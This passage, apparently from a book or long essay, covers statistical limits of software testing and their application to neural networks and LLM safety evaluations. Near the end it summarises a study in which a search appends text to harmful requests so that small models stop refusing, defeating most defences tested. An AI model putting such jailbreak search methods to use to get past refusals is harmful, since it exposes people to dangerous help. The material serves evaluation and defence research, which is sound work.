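Two other results suggest that many false rules survive further testing. In *Improving Dynamic Specification Inference with LLM-Generated Counterexamples*, Balestra, Nolasco and Molina had a language model write tests to find counterexamples to inferred rules. These tests eliminated at most about 12% of the invalid rules and raised the share of correct rules by up to 7%. Hellendoorn and colleagues instead ran 100 random selections from each project's tests and called a rule valid only if all the relevant runs supported it. Nearly 30% of the rules that people had judged false still passed. Each project's runs all drew on the same test suite,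 so they shared its gaps.

A proof can cover inputs that no test includes. Nimmer and Ernst (2001), in *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, passed Daikon's rules to ESC/Java, a static checker, which analyses a program's code without running it. For a 40-line stack program, Daikon inferred 88 rules. ESC/Java proved 70 of them, and its language couldn't express the other 18. For a 30-line program that manages sets of numbers, ESC/Java proved 80 of the 82 rules it could express. The other two just happened to hold in the tests, such as a rule that the second-to-last element never points to the last.

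The results were more mixed on seven other programs. Some unproved rules were artefacts of the tests, such as the rule that a denominator never exceeds 19,719,720. Others were true, so a failed proof doesn't show that a rule is false. In those cases, the checker was too weak to prove the rule or needed a further fact that Daikon had no template for.

A successful proof can also depend on the tests. The rules proved for the stack program included the one about nulls, which Ernst, Perkins and colleagues describe as an accident of the test suite. A rule can be both proved and accidental because ESC/Java assumes that a method's preconditions hold when it checks the method, and Daikon had inferred those preconditions from the same test runs. Since the program allows nulls, the proof must rely on a precondition that no caller adds one. The proof covers every input that meets this precondition,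 but the only evidence that real callers will meet it comes from the tests.

*Proving or Disproving Likely Invariants with Constraint Reasoning* (Denmat, Gotlieb and Ducassé, 2005) describes a method that can also refute rules. It translates a program into equations and conditions, adds the negation of the rule, and uses a constraint solver to search for values that satisfy them all. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the rule holds. The search may run too long to give an answer.

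They demonstrate this on a small function that takes two whole numbers, n and r. It returns r + 1 if n is positive and odd, and r otherwise. Daikon watched 25 tests that together covered every branch of the code, and inferred three rules:

- If r is 0, the result is 0. The solver refuted this with n = 1 and r = 0, which gives 1.
- If the result is 0, then r is 0. The solver refuted this with n = 1 and r = −1, which gives 0.
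- The result is never less than r. The solver proved this.

Even the third rule can fail on a real computer. The proof treats r + 1 as ordinary arithmetic, but if r is the largest number the format can hold, adding 1 overflows. C doesn't define the result, and on many machines it would be the most negative number, which is less than r. The proof therefore covers only runs without overflow.

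## What random sampling proves by itself

When no prover can prove or refute a rule, the evidence has to come from running the program. If the tester draws the inputs at random, the results support an exact statement about untried inputs, even if the tester doesn't know how the program works.

Let *p* be the probability that the property fails on one randomly drawn input. If the draws are independent, *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester picks a small error probability δ, usually 5%, and rules out every value of *p* that would make a clean run less likely than δ. The remaining values satisfy

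p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

and the tester can state this zero-failure bound with confidence 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for trials in which no patient had a given side effect.

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that limit tenfold requires ten times as many tests, unless the tester makes further assumptions, such as those used in extreme-value forecasts.

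The 95% means that if *p* were above the limit, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that *p* is below the limit, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. Kaur calculates how often a faulty model would pass AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, without a single failure. A model that gives harmful help on 1% of such prompts would pass only 0.5% of the time, but one that does so on 0.1% would pass 59.4% of the time.

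According to *MCPA* (Böhme, 2019), such bounds require that every run ends, that the tester can observe whether the property held, and that the runs are independent draws from the distribution the claim concerns. The program can be anything, including a trained neural network. The size of the input space doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 draws give the same bound for a small function as for a language model with 10⁴⁷ possible prompts.

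Some computer scientists have rejected extrapolation from software tests altogether. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme 2018) discusses an objection that John Rushby raised in 1992. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, but a program may treat an untested input quite differently from its tested neighbours. Böhme correctly replies that modern statistical tools don't assume continuity. They don't need to, because they give no information about any particular untested input. The function that fails only on 7919 has a failure rate of 2⁻³², which is within the 0.1% limit, but the claim that it never fails is still false. No finite number of random draws lowers the limit to zero.

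Netflix handled 86.4 billion requests a day in 2018. For a day in which none of them exposed a security flaw, Böhme calculates an upper limit of 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ with 99% confidence. Böhme describes this as a limit on the probability that an unexposed flaw exists, but the formula only limits how often requests expose a flaw. Even if a flaw were certain to exist, the limit would hold if only one request in a trillion exposed it.

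### When some tests fail

If *k* of *n* tests fail, the tester can calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end, p_U, is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have probability δ/2. Its lower end, p_L, is the rate at which *k* or more would have that probability:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n,i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ/2

Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n,i) p_Lⁱ (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ/2

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose *i* tests out of *n*. Claude 2 gave at least one bad response on 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur reports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for this rate, with the upper end more than nine times the lower.

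With no failures, the two-sided 95% interval runs from zero to about 3.7/n. Its upper end is higher than the rule of three's 3/n because the interval splits the 5% error equally between its two sides. One failure in 3,000 tests disproves a claim that the property holds for every input, but it hardly affects a claim about the failure rate over the sampled distribution, since the one-sided upper limit rises only from 0.10% to 0.16%.

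Testers often use simpler intervals based on the normal distribution, which can be very inaccurate when failures are rare. The most common is the Wald interval. In Böhme's simulations, it sometimes contained the true value only 10% of the time, despite a nominal 95%. When no test fails, it shrinks to the single value zero, however few tests were run.

Comparing two models takes more data than showing that one model's failure rate is below a given limit. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate. A tester needs only 299 prompts to show with 95% confidence that one model's harm rate is below 1%, provided none of them produces a harmful response.

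### Many candidate rules, one sample

The zero-failure bound covers one rule that the tester chose in advance, while Daikon checks a huge number of candidate rules against the same runs. Böhme's procedure also checks many properties at once, and uses the same number of runs however many there are. Its 95% guarantee therefore applies to each property separately, not to all of them together. If 20 properties each fail slightly more often than the bound allows, independently of one another, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes every test.

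The correction is short. A rule that fails with probability above ε survives *n* independent samples with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. So if there are |H| candidates, the probability that any rule this bad survives is at most |H|e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

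n ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a million candidates, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is (13.82 + 3.00)/0.001, or about 16,800 samples. With 95% confidence, every rule that holds on all of them fails on at most 0.1% of inputs from the same distribution. A single rule needs about 3,000 samples, so checking a million rules takes less than six times as many.

Inferred invariants therefore generalise beyond the observed runs, but only as claims about the distribution of runs. In the flight example, the rule that there is always a seat left fails, but on at most 0.1% of calls.

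|H| has to include every rule the detector could have reported, not just the survivors. Daikon fills in the limits of a range after looking at the data, so for one 32-bit variable the range template alone stands for about 2⁶³ rules. Thanks to the logarithm, this raises the requirement only to about 46,700 samples. If a language model proposes rules after seeing the runs, the count covers everything it could have written. For rules of up to 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that means about 544,000 samples. It is much cheaper to let the model propose rules from one set of runs and then test them on new ones. A thousand proposals need only about 9,900 new samples.

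The guarantee also applies to each surviving rule separately. If 1,000 survivors each fail on a separate 0.1% of inputs, every input violates one of them. To limit the probability that a new input violates at least one survivor, the tester has to allow for every possible set of survivors. A million candidates have 2^1,000,000 subsets, for which the formula gives a worst case of about 693 million samples. Fewer are needed if the rules tend to fail on the same inputs.

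Published confidence figures for inferred rules can sound stronger than they are. *Data-Driven Template-Free Invariant Generation* (2023) describes a tool that revises a candidate rule when sampled program runs violate it. The final rules survived more than 72 rounds of sampling, so the paper concludes that each is likely to be valid at a level of 0.95. But 72 rounds without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that a rule holds in at least 95% of rounds, so it could still fail in one out of 20.

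### Inferring the whole program

Testers may also want to know whether their tests reveal everything a program does. In the early 1980s Elaine Weyuker, and at almost the same time Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin, proposed judging a set of tests by what a learner could infer from it. The set has inference adequacy if a learning algorithm that sees only the tested inputs and outputs can build a model that matches the program on every input.

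Fraser and Walkinshaw, in *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing*, illustrate the idea with a program that divides a person's weight by the square of their height and sorts the result into five categories, from "underweight" to "very obese". A bug puts the border between "normal" and "overweight" at 21 instead of 25. Five tests, one per category, cover every path through the code, and the program gives the right answer on all of them. They miss the bug because none of them produces a value between 21 and 25. Nobody could reconstruct the formula from five rows of heights, weights and categories, so the tests are inadequate by Weyuker's standard.

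An adequate set would still not show that the program is correct, because even a perfect reconstruction of the program would include the wrong border, which somebody would have to recognise as wrong.

The definition is also circular. The tester has to try more inputs to check that the model matches the program on every input, and Weyuker suggested using a second, possibly random, set of tests. But Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* that there is no reason to trust the second set more than the first. Fraser and Walkinshaw avoid the problem by only estimating how often the model mispredicts the program. They draw both sets from the same fixed distribution and count the mispredictions on the second, which gives an ordinary failure rate to which the Clopper-Pearson interval applies. They acknowledge that both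 sets may miss the same rare behaviour.

Learning a model of an arbitrary program is very hard. Walkinshaw and colleagues instead describe each run only by which statements of the code it executes. The learner must learn whether the tests execute each statement always, never or sometimes. For *k* statements there are 3ᵏ possible patterns, so the finite-hypothesis bound becomes (k ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/ε. The tester can calculate this bound without running the program.

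Their example program has 16 blocks of code and classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. With ε and δ both at 10%, the bound is 199 tests. They drew whole-number lengths from 1 to 10, and the 112th test was the first to reach the line for equilateral triangles. If they had drawn lengths from 1 to 100, only one test in 10,000 would have had three equal sides, and 199 tests would have missed that line 98% of the time. The bound of 199 would still have been correct, because a further test would very rarely have contradicted the inferred pattern.

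Walkinshaw and colleagues also treat ε as a limit on how much reachable code the tests haven't executed. That doesn't follow from the theorem, since a very rare input can trigger a large part of a program that common inputs don't. They recognise that such cases could make the bound unreliable.

In practice it worked well as a rule for when to stop testing. They applied it to 7,198 Java classes and compared the recommended number of random tests with twice that number, leaving out 335 classes on which the tests crashed or ran out of time or memory. Doubling the tests raised the share of executed statements by more than 10 percentage points in only 22 classes. These were mostly larger, with a median of 129 statements compared with 14 for the rest. The share of planted faults that the tests caught changed by no more than 10 percentage points in 99.6% of classes.

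But both sets of tests came from the same generator, so comparing them can't reveal code that the generator never reaches. In a second experiment, 2,400 simulated drives of a self-driving system executed only 10% of the statements in one file, the same 10% that the recommended 715 drives had already reached. More drives of this kind would probably add little, although 90% of the file remained untested.

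### Behaviour that hasn't appeared yet

All of these bounds concern rules that a person or tool has written down. A tester may also want to know how likely the next run is to show a kind of behaviour that hasn't yet appeared in the sample. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

The usual estimate of the chance that the next sample will be of a new kind is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of samples. If a tester sorts 1,000 replies from a language model into kinds and 20 kinds occur once each, the estimate is 2%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and largely credited it to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working to break the Enigma code. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

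One way to justify the estimate f₁/n is to set aside one of the *n* samples at random. Its kind is missing from the others exactly when it occurs once in the whole sample, which has probability f₁/n. The average of f₁/n therefore equals the average missing mass after n − 1 draws. This is slightly more than the average missing mass after *n* draws, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

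*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this estimate to software testing by treating program behaviours as species and test inputs as sampled animals. Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image library and counted each path through the code as a species, with crashing and non-crashing runs as separate species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gives a missing mass of about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the estimate was 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer found no crashes, so any crash would be a new species, and Böhme treats the missing mass as an upper bound on the probability that the next input causes one.

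For crashes alone, the zero-failure bound would be much lower, about 0.05 in a million if the 63.6 million inputs were independent. The missing mass is higher because it also includes harmless new paths. It is more useful when the tester wants to know how much behaviour remains unexplored and can't say in advance what a failure would look like.

It is also only an estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a theorem by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz that limits its error. With probability at least 1 − γ, the true missing mass differs from f₁/n by no more than

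1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 3,000 independent samples and γ = 0.05, this margin is about 9 percentage points. For 63.6 million samples, it is about 640 in a million, or 90 times Böhme's estimate. The theorem holds for every possible distribution, and the actual error is probably much smaller, but the guarantee is far weaker than the estimate suggests.

The result also depends on how the tester sorts behaviours into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies f₁/n to samples from language models and groups them by wording, so paraphrases count as different kinds and the missing mass looks larger. Coarse groups make it look smaller. If the only kinds are "refusal" and "compliance" and all 1,000 replies are refusals, no kind occurs exactly once and the estimate is zero, while the zero-failure bound for the same replies is 0.3%.

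Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, stress that the same formula measures different things for a fuzzer and for users. A bug counts as common in a fuzzing run if the tool often finds it, and in a beta test if many early users encounter it. A bug on the sign-in screen matters far more to users than ten bugs in an obscure settings menu, though a fuzzer might find those ten more easily.

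To estimate the users' risk, a developer needs a record of every encounter with a bug, such as automatic crash reports. A public list of bugs is not enough, because people usually report each bug only once, so almost every bug would count as seen once and the estimate would be close to 100%.

They call f₁/n a conservative upper bound because it is too high on average. In one of their simulations, software has 20 equally common bugs and testers record 25 encounters. The estimate averaged 29.3% and the missing mass averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the samples. With 100 encounters this rose to 89%, because about 89% of those samples had already found all 20 bugs, leaving nothing to underestimate. In the rest, the true value was at least 5%, and the estimate would almost always have been lower. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest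 adding a margin for sampling error, but McAllester and Ortiz's margin is 52 percentage points for 100 encounters.

They also argue that the estimate covers bugs hidden behind other bugs, because no more users can reach the hidden bug than reach the one in front. This argument holds if the bug in front is undiscovered. If testers already know that it stops 10% of users, it isn't part of the missing mass, and fixing it lets those users into code that nobody has tried. They claim only that an estimate is valid for the software in its current state, so developers need a new one after each fix.

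### What voids these results

Dependence between draws is easy to overlook. Test prompts often come in families built from one template, and a model that refuses one member will probably refuse the others. For families of *m* prompts whose results have correlation ρ, Kaur approximates the effective sample size by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts in families of 25 give about as much information as 880 independent ones. If every prompt in a family got the same result, the 3,000 would be equivalent to 120, and a run with no failures would put an upper bound of 2.5% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%.

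*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) samples 100 replies to each of 90 prompts, then multiplies the average failure rate by the expected number of queries to predict failures in use. The 9,000 replies give a precise average for these 90 prompts, but only 90 samples from the space of prompts. If each prompt either always or never caused a failure, 9,000 clean replies would limit the failure rate on new prompts to 3.3%, not 0.03%.

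The choice of unit can change a safety verdict. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an automated evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting the same components separately under different conditions gives 54 cases and lowers the limit to 5.4%. The paper sensibly bases its verdict on the 20 components.

Adaptive testing deliberately makes each test depend on earlier results. If an attacker sends a model 100 messages and bases each on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole exchange as one trial. To run a second trial, the attacker has to start again with nothing carried over. Fuzzers also adapt, by building new inputs from old ones that reached new code. Böhme found that his estimates still became more accurate over time, but they could miss sudden jumps in coverage. Ten minutes into one run, he forecast that the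 tests would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements by the 15-minute mark, but they had executed 83.3%.

A bound also stops applying when the distribution of inputs or the system changes. A new version of a model needs a new sample, and the same version may need one if its instructions or settings change. In the repeated-sampling experiment, the failure rate of GPT-OSS 20B fell noticeably as the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random its replies are. Real users' prompts may also differ from the test prompts.

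Developers can also spoil a test by using it to improve the model. If they train the model on 3,000 test prompts until it handles them all correctly, it may have learned only those prompts, so passing the test puts no useful limit on failures elsewhere. The finite-hypothesis bound could in principle allow for this by counting every model that training could have produced. But a network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, so the bound would require about 11 trillion samples to reach a limit of 0.1%. Choosing the best of 20 finished versions weakens the limit much less, since passing all 3,000 tests still gives a limit of 0.2%.

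The simplest remedy is to test the repaired program on a new sample, as Böhme does, until the upper limit on its failure rate falls below the lower limit for the original program. For Claude 2, whose lower limit was 0.33%, that would take about 900 new prompts without a failure.

Testers run into a similar problem when they choose the property after seeing the data. A tester who reads 1,000 replies might notice that none of them mentions a date and conclude that the model mentions dates at most 0.3% of the time. But the tester could have noticed thousands of other patterns, and some were bound to hold by chance. The tester has to either count all of those patterns in |H|, which a person can rarely do, or test the rule on new replies. Kaur recommends that developers publish the harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria before testing.

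The bounds apply only to failures that the oracle detects. If the oracle misses half of all harmful replies at random, 3,000 tests with no detected failures give an upper bound of 0.2% on the true rate, instead of 0.1%. If it always misses one kind of harmful reply, the tests give no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

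## The assumption that carries program tests to untested inputs, and why networks break it

Random sampling can put an upper bound on how often a property fails, but it can't show that the property holds on a particular untested input. Engineers often infer that it does when they test ordinary programs. Someone who has tested a sorting program on a few dozen lists will usually trust it with a new one. That trust rests on an assumption about the program as well as on the test results.

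Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, made such assumptions part of the definition of a test. They write the argument from tests to correctness roughly as

assumptions about the program + passing tests ⇒ the program is correct

If a faulty program passes every test, at least one of the assumptions is false for that program. Stronger assumptions let a tester run fewer tests. Practical testing falls between trying every input, which requires almost no assumptions, and assuming that the program is correct, which requires no tests.

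### Uniformity and regularity

The uniformity hypothesis is the assumption that if a property holds for one member of a group of inputs, it holds for the whole group. Let *D* be the group and let φ(x) mean "the program satisfies the property on input *x*". A 1995 survey by Gaudel, *Testing can be formal, too*, gives the hypothesis as

for every x₀ in D: φ(x₀) ⇒ (φ(x) for every x in D)

The members of *D* therefore either all pass or all fail, so testing one of them is enough. Bernot and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong and may look unreasonable, but they point out that testers often make it without saying so.

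The regularity hypothesis is about size. Let |x| be some measure of an input's size, such as the length of a list, and let *k* be a limit:

(φ(x) for every x with |x| ≤ k) ⇒ (φ(x) for every x)

Under the regularity hypothesis, if the property holds on all inputs up to size *k*, it also holds on larger ones. For a sorting program, regularity with *k* = 3 means the tester needs to check only lists of up to three elements, but those elements can still be any numbers. The uniformity hypothesis then lets the tester try just one choice of numbers from each group.

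The result depends on how the tester forms the groups. Bernot and colleagues give the example of a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. One rule in its specification is that a new number no larger than the list's first element goes in front. A tester who treats all pairs of numbers as one group might pick 2 as the new number and 0 as the first element. The rule's condition is then false, so the test passes whatever the program does. The group should contain only pairs that meet the condition.

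Gaudel reports an experiment that comes close to testing uniformity directly. The researchers used a small C procedure that filters out doubtful measurements in a nuclear safety shutdown system, along with 1,345 versions of it containing inserted faults. They built five sets of 282 tests from the same groups, picking different arbitrary members each time. The five sets caught between 96.5% and 97.8% of the altered versions, so the choice of members made little difference. But between 29 and 47 altered versions passed each set, and for any that really behaved wrongly, one of the assumptions was false.

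Forming groups can also reveal overlooked cases. For the door controls of an automatic subway, 25 rules led to 254 tests, 230 of which involved the emergency stop. Some of them combined conditions that the certification process had not yet considered.

Choosing a size limit requires some knowledge of the code. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, warn that testers should consider details such as array bounds when they choose *k*. A program that stores a stack in a 100-place array may work for every stack of up to 100 elements and fail at 101. A tester who has seen the array declaration knows to try 101, while one who hasn't might reasonably stop at ten.

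### A function with three branches

The following function compares two 32-bit integers:

```
compare(a, b):
    if a < b: return -1
    if a > b: return 1
    return 0
```

The property is that the result is −1 when *a* is smaller, 1 when *a* is larger and 0 when they are equal. A tester's three inputs, (3, 8), (8, 3) and (5, 5), all pass. There are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion, but the three tests are convincing because the source code shows which inputs each one represents. Every pair with *a* smaller than *b* takes the first branch, which always returns −1, and the other two branches are just as simple. The uniformity hypothesis doesn't have to be assumed here, because it can be proved by reading three lines of code.

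Another programmer might write the function like this:

```
compare(a, b):
    d = a - b
    if d < 0: return -1
    if d > 0: return 1
    return 0
```

It passes the same three tests, but it is wrong. In a language such as Java, a result too large for 32 bits wraps round to the other end of the range, so subtracting −2 billion from 2 billion gives −294,967,296 instead of 4 billion. The function then returns −1 although *a* is larger, so the group "*a* is larger than *b*" is no longer uniform.

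A generator that draws whole numbers between −20 and 20 would never find this fault, while one that draws uniformly from all 32-bit integers would hit it about one time in four. A programmer can also find it by reading the code, because the subtraction is visible and programmers know that subtraction can overflow. They therefore know where to split the group, and can test the two parts separately or have a prover check each one.

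Real programs are longer, and nobody proves uniformity for most of them. But engineers have usually read at least some of the code, or can ask someone who has. They know that a sorting program compares and moves elements, and that it doesn't treat lists containing 7919 specially. Their trust in how the program handles untested inputs comes largely from such knowledge.

### Size is not the difference

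The comparison function has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for both, so the larger number of inputs doesn't explain the problem with neural networks.

Many ordinary programs have far more possible inputs than a language model with 100-token prompts. There are about 10⁹⁶³³ lists of 1,000 32-bit integers, yet people trust programs to sort them. If the number of possible inputs were the obstacle, a sorting program would be much harder to trust than the language model.

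For a neural network, nobody knows how to divide the inputs into groups that it treats alike. The code that runs a language model is short and readable, but it doesn't help, because it multiplies and adds in the same order for nearly every prompt, so almost all prompts of a given length follow one path. If testers grouped inputs by path, as they can for the comparison function, they would put a request for a bread recipe and a request of the same length for a poison in the same group, and use one test for both. The model responds differently to the two requests because of its billions of weights, which have no visible branches that testers could use to group inputs.

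Testers can still propose their own groups, such as inputs that are close together, inputs that mean the same thing, or inputs that activate the same neurons.

### Inputs that are close together

Researchers have known since 2013 that an image classifier can recognise a photograph of a panda and then fail to recognise it after a change too small for a person to notice. This violates a uniformity hypothesis that looks very safe, which treats a photograph and all such near-copies as one group. The altered photographs are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has constructed to make a network fail, usually by very slightly changing an input it handles correctly.

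These failures seem to contradict ordinary test results, because the same networks handle much larger random changes quite well. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains how both can be true.

Suppose a classifier has a linear boundary, meaning that its answer changes when the input crosses a flat plane. Let x₀ be a correctly classified image at distance *d* from the boundary, with *n* numbers describing its pixels. A tester adds Gaussian noise, which changes each of these numbers by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. In any single direction, the noise is a normal random variable with standard deviation σ, however large *n* is. The error rate μ is therefore the probability that this variable exceeds *d*:

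μ = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *t*. For an error rate of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(0.001) is about −3.09, so the boundary is about 3.09σ away.

The noise as a whole is much longer than that. Its squared length is the sum of *n* squares that average σ² each, so its length is about σ√n. The colour images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection for training and testing classifiers, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072 and the typical length is about 55σ. The classifier is therefore right on 99.9% of the noisy copies, which are about 55σ from the original image, even though there is an error only 3.09σ away, about 18 times closer. Random noise is spread over 3,072 directions, so little of it usually points towards the error, whereas someone looking for an error can put the whole change into that direction.

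The effect disappears in three dimensions, where a typical noise vector is about 1.7σ long, shorter than the distance to the boundary. Intuitions about closeness formed in ordinary space are therefore a poor guide to images.

More testing doesn't help much either. Showing that the error rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion clean samples and moves the boundary only from 3.09σ to 6σ. Moving it to 55σ, where the noisy copies are, would require an error rate of about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹.

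The boundary of a neural network isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the linear formula still works. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network was wrong 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In another test, a large image classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture for a miniature poodle. Those copies were about 31.4 away from the original. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and they found one at 0.189. When they searched for any wrong answer, they found one at 0.024, about 1,300 times closer than the noisy copies.

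A differently shaped boundary wouldn't avoid the problem. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if any classifier is wrong on a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, no boundary keeps errors farther from the noisy copies than a linear one. The theorem bounds distances from the noisy copies, not from the original image, so it doesn't guarantee an error near the clean panda, and the evidence for one comes from the measurements.

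*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews related theorems showing that the probability that an input has a nearby failure approaches one as the number of dimensions grows. The theorems assume that inputs are fairly spread out, with no region of very high density. Ford and colleagues caution that such proofs typically use simple artificial distributions. Natural images may well be distributed differently, so the theorems make nearby failures unsurprising but don't prove that every image classifier must have them.

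Developers can reduce the problem by training a network on adversarial examples. In Ford and colleagues' tests, this increased the distance to the nearest error, mainly because it also lowered the error rate on noisy inputs. But they note that such networks remain sensitive to slightly larger changes to the input.

One can also prove uniformity for a small neighbourhood. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the true probability of that answer is 99.9%, the same geometry guarantees that the vote can't change within 3.09σ of the input, whatever the network. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on a single copy, and the method has to run the network many times for each input.

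### Prompts that differ in a few tokens

The smallest possible edit to a prompt changes a whole token, so a prompt can't change imperceptibly. Testers can still group prompts by how many tokens differ between them. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied whether any input within such a group makes a model misbehave, rather than how the model behaves on average.

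They took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and three fairly small open models, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A search procedure with full access to each model looked for text to append to each request so that the model would not refuse it. They tested each model without protection and with each of four deterministic defences, which always treat the same input the same way, for a total of 15 combinations. In 14 of them the models refused none of the 50 modified requests, and in the other they refused 2%.

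Some caution is needed with these figures, because any reply without refusal phrases counted against the model, even if it was useless to an attacker. All three models are also small by current standards, and most real attackers don't have full access to the model and its defences. But the result is strong evidence against this kind of uniformity hypothesis. A developer who sees one of these models refuse a request can't conclude that it will refuse the same request with extra text added.

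The model still refused at least four fifths of the modified requests under two defences that randomly change the input before the model reads it, and between 62% and 68% under a third. Chen and colleagues don't take this as evidence of safety. Other attacks might succeed where this one failed, and randomness makes the inputs that get past refusal harder to find without removing them.

They therefore also calculated what can be proved about safety detectors, which are models that label a request as harmful or not. They used a version of randomised smoothing that replaces tokens at random and averages the detector's outputs. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the proof covered changes to about two tokens on average. For one based on Llama-3-8B, it covered about six, but only for changes within a block of text after the request.

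With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 20-token request has about 1.9 trillion variants in which exactly two tokens differ. One certificate covers all of them, which no amount of testing could do. But they are a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and an attacker can change more than two tokens.

A much larger radius wouldn't be desirable, though, because a good detector should distinguish "How do I make a bomb?" from "How do I make a cake?", which differ in a single word. Chen and colleagues observe that 20 extra tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a safe one. A detector that labels everything as harmful would be stable under any change, but useless. Grouping prompts by the number of different tokens therefore puts harmful requests with harmless ones and separates paraphrases that should get the same label.

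### Inputs that mean the same

For a claim such as "the model refuses to explain how to make this poison", the natural group is all the ways to ask for it. If the model treated them alike, one refusal would be enough to establish the claim. Most people probably have this grouping in mind when they read a general statement about a model.

But a model receives tokens, not meanings. Even an extra space can change how a text splits into tokens, as Chen and colleagues point out. So two prompts that look identical to a reader can be different inputs, and only experiments can show whether the model responds to them the same way.

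In November 2026 Google researchers published a benchmark that measures this kind of consistency, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It consists of questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related variants. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the researchers keep 432 of the prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

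The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When passing a family required being right on all four variants across repeated tries, they passed 85.8% of the families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on a more lenient measure, which gives credit if the model succeeds within several tries. So these models could do every kind of task in the benchmark, but they failed at least once in about one family in seven.

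This is close to a direct test of the uniformity hypothesis. In those families some answers were right and others wrong, so a tester who saw only one right answer would have wrongly concluded that all the rest were right.

The results also partly support the hypothesis. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get all four variants right on two tries each only about 78% of the time, and less often with more tries. The observed figure is 85.8%, so errors must cluster in certain families. A correct answer to one variant is therefore some evidence about the others, though not enough to replace testing them.

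Humanity's First Exam doesn't separate two possible causes of inconsistency. A model may fail because the question is slightly different, or because its replies are sampled at random and that one happened to be wrong. Related variants can also differ in meaning, so the benchmark doesn't test paraphrasing alone.

The percentages also don't carry over to other kinds of question. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that miscounts mugs may still refuse harmful requests very consistently. The weaker models did far worse than the top five. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and the strict measure ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

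The published safety results support regularity no better than they support uniformity. Claude Opus 5 scored perfectly on single-message requests about child safety but did worse in longer conversations. A tester who measured input size by the number of messages, and assumed that good behaviour on one message would carry over to many, would have missed this weakness. Stopping at one message would need a good argument, and a network has no array declaration on which to base one.

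### Inputs that activate the same neurons

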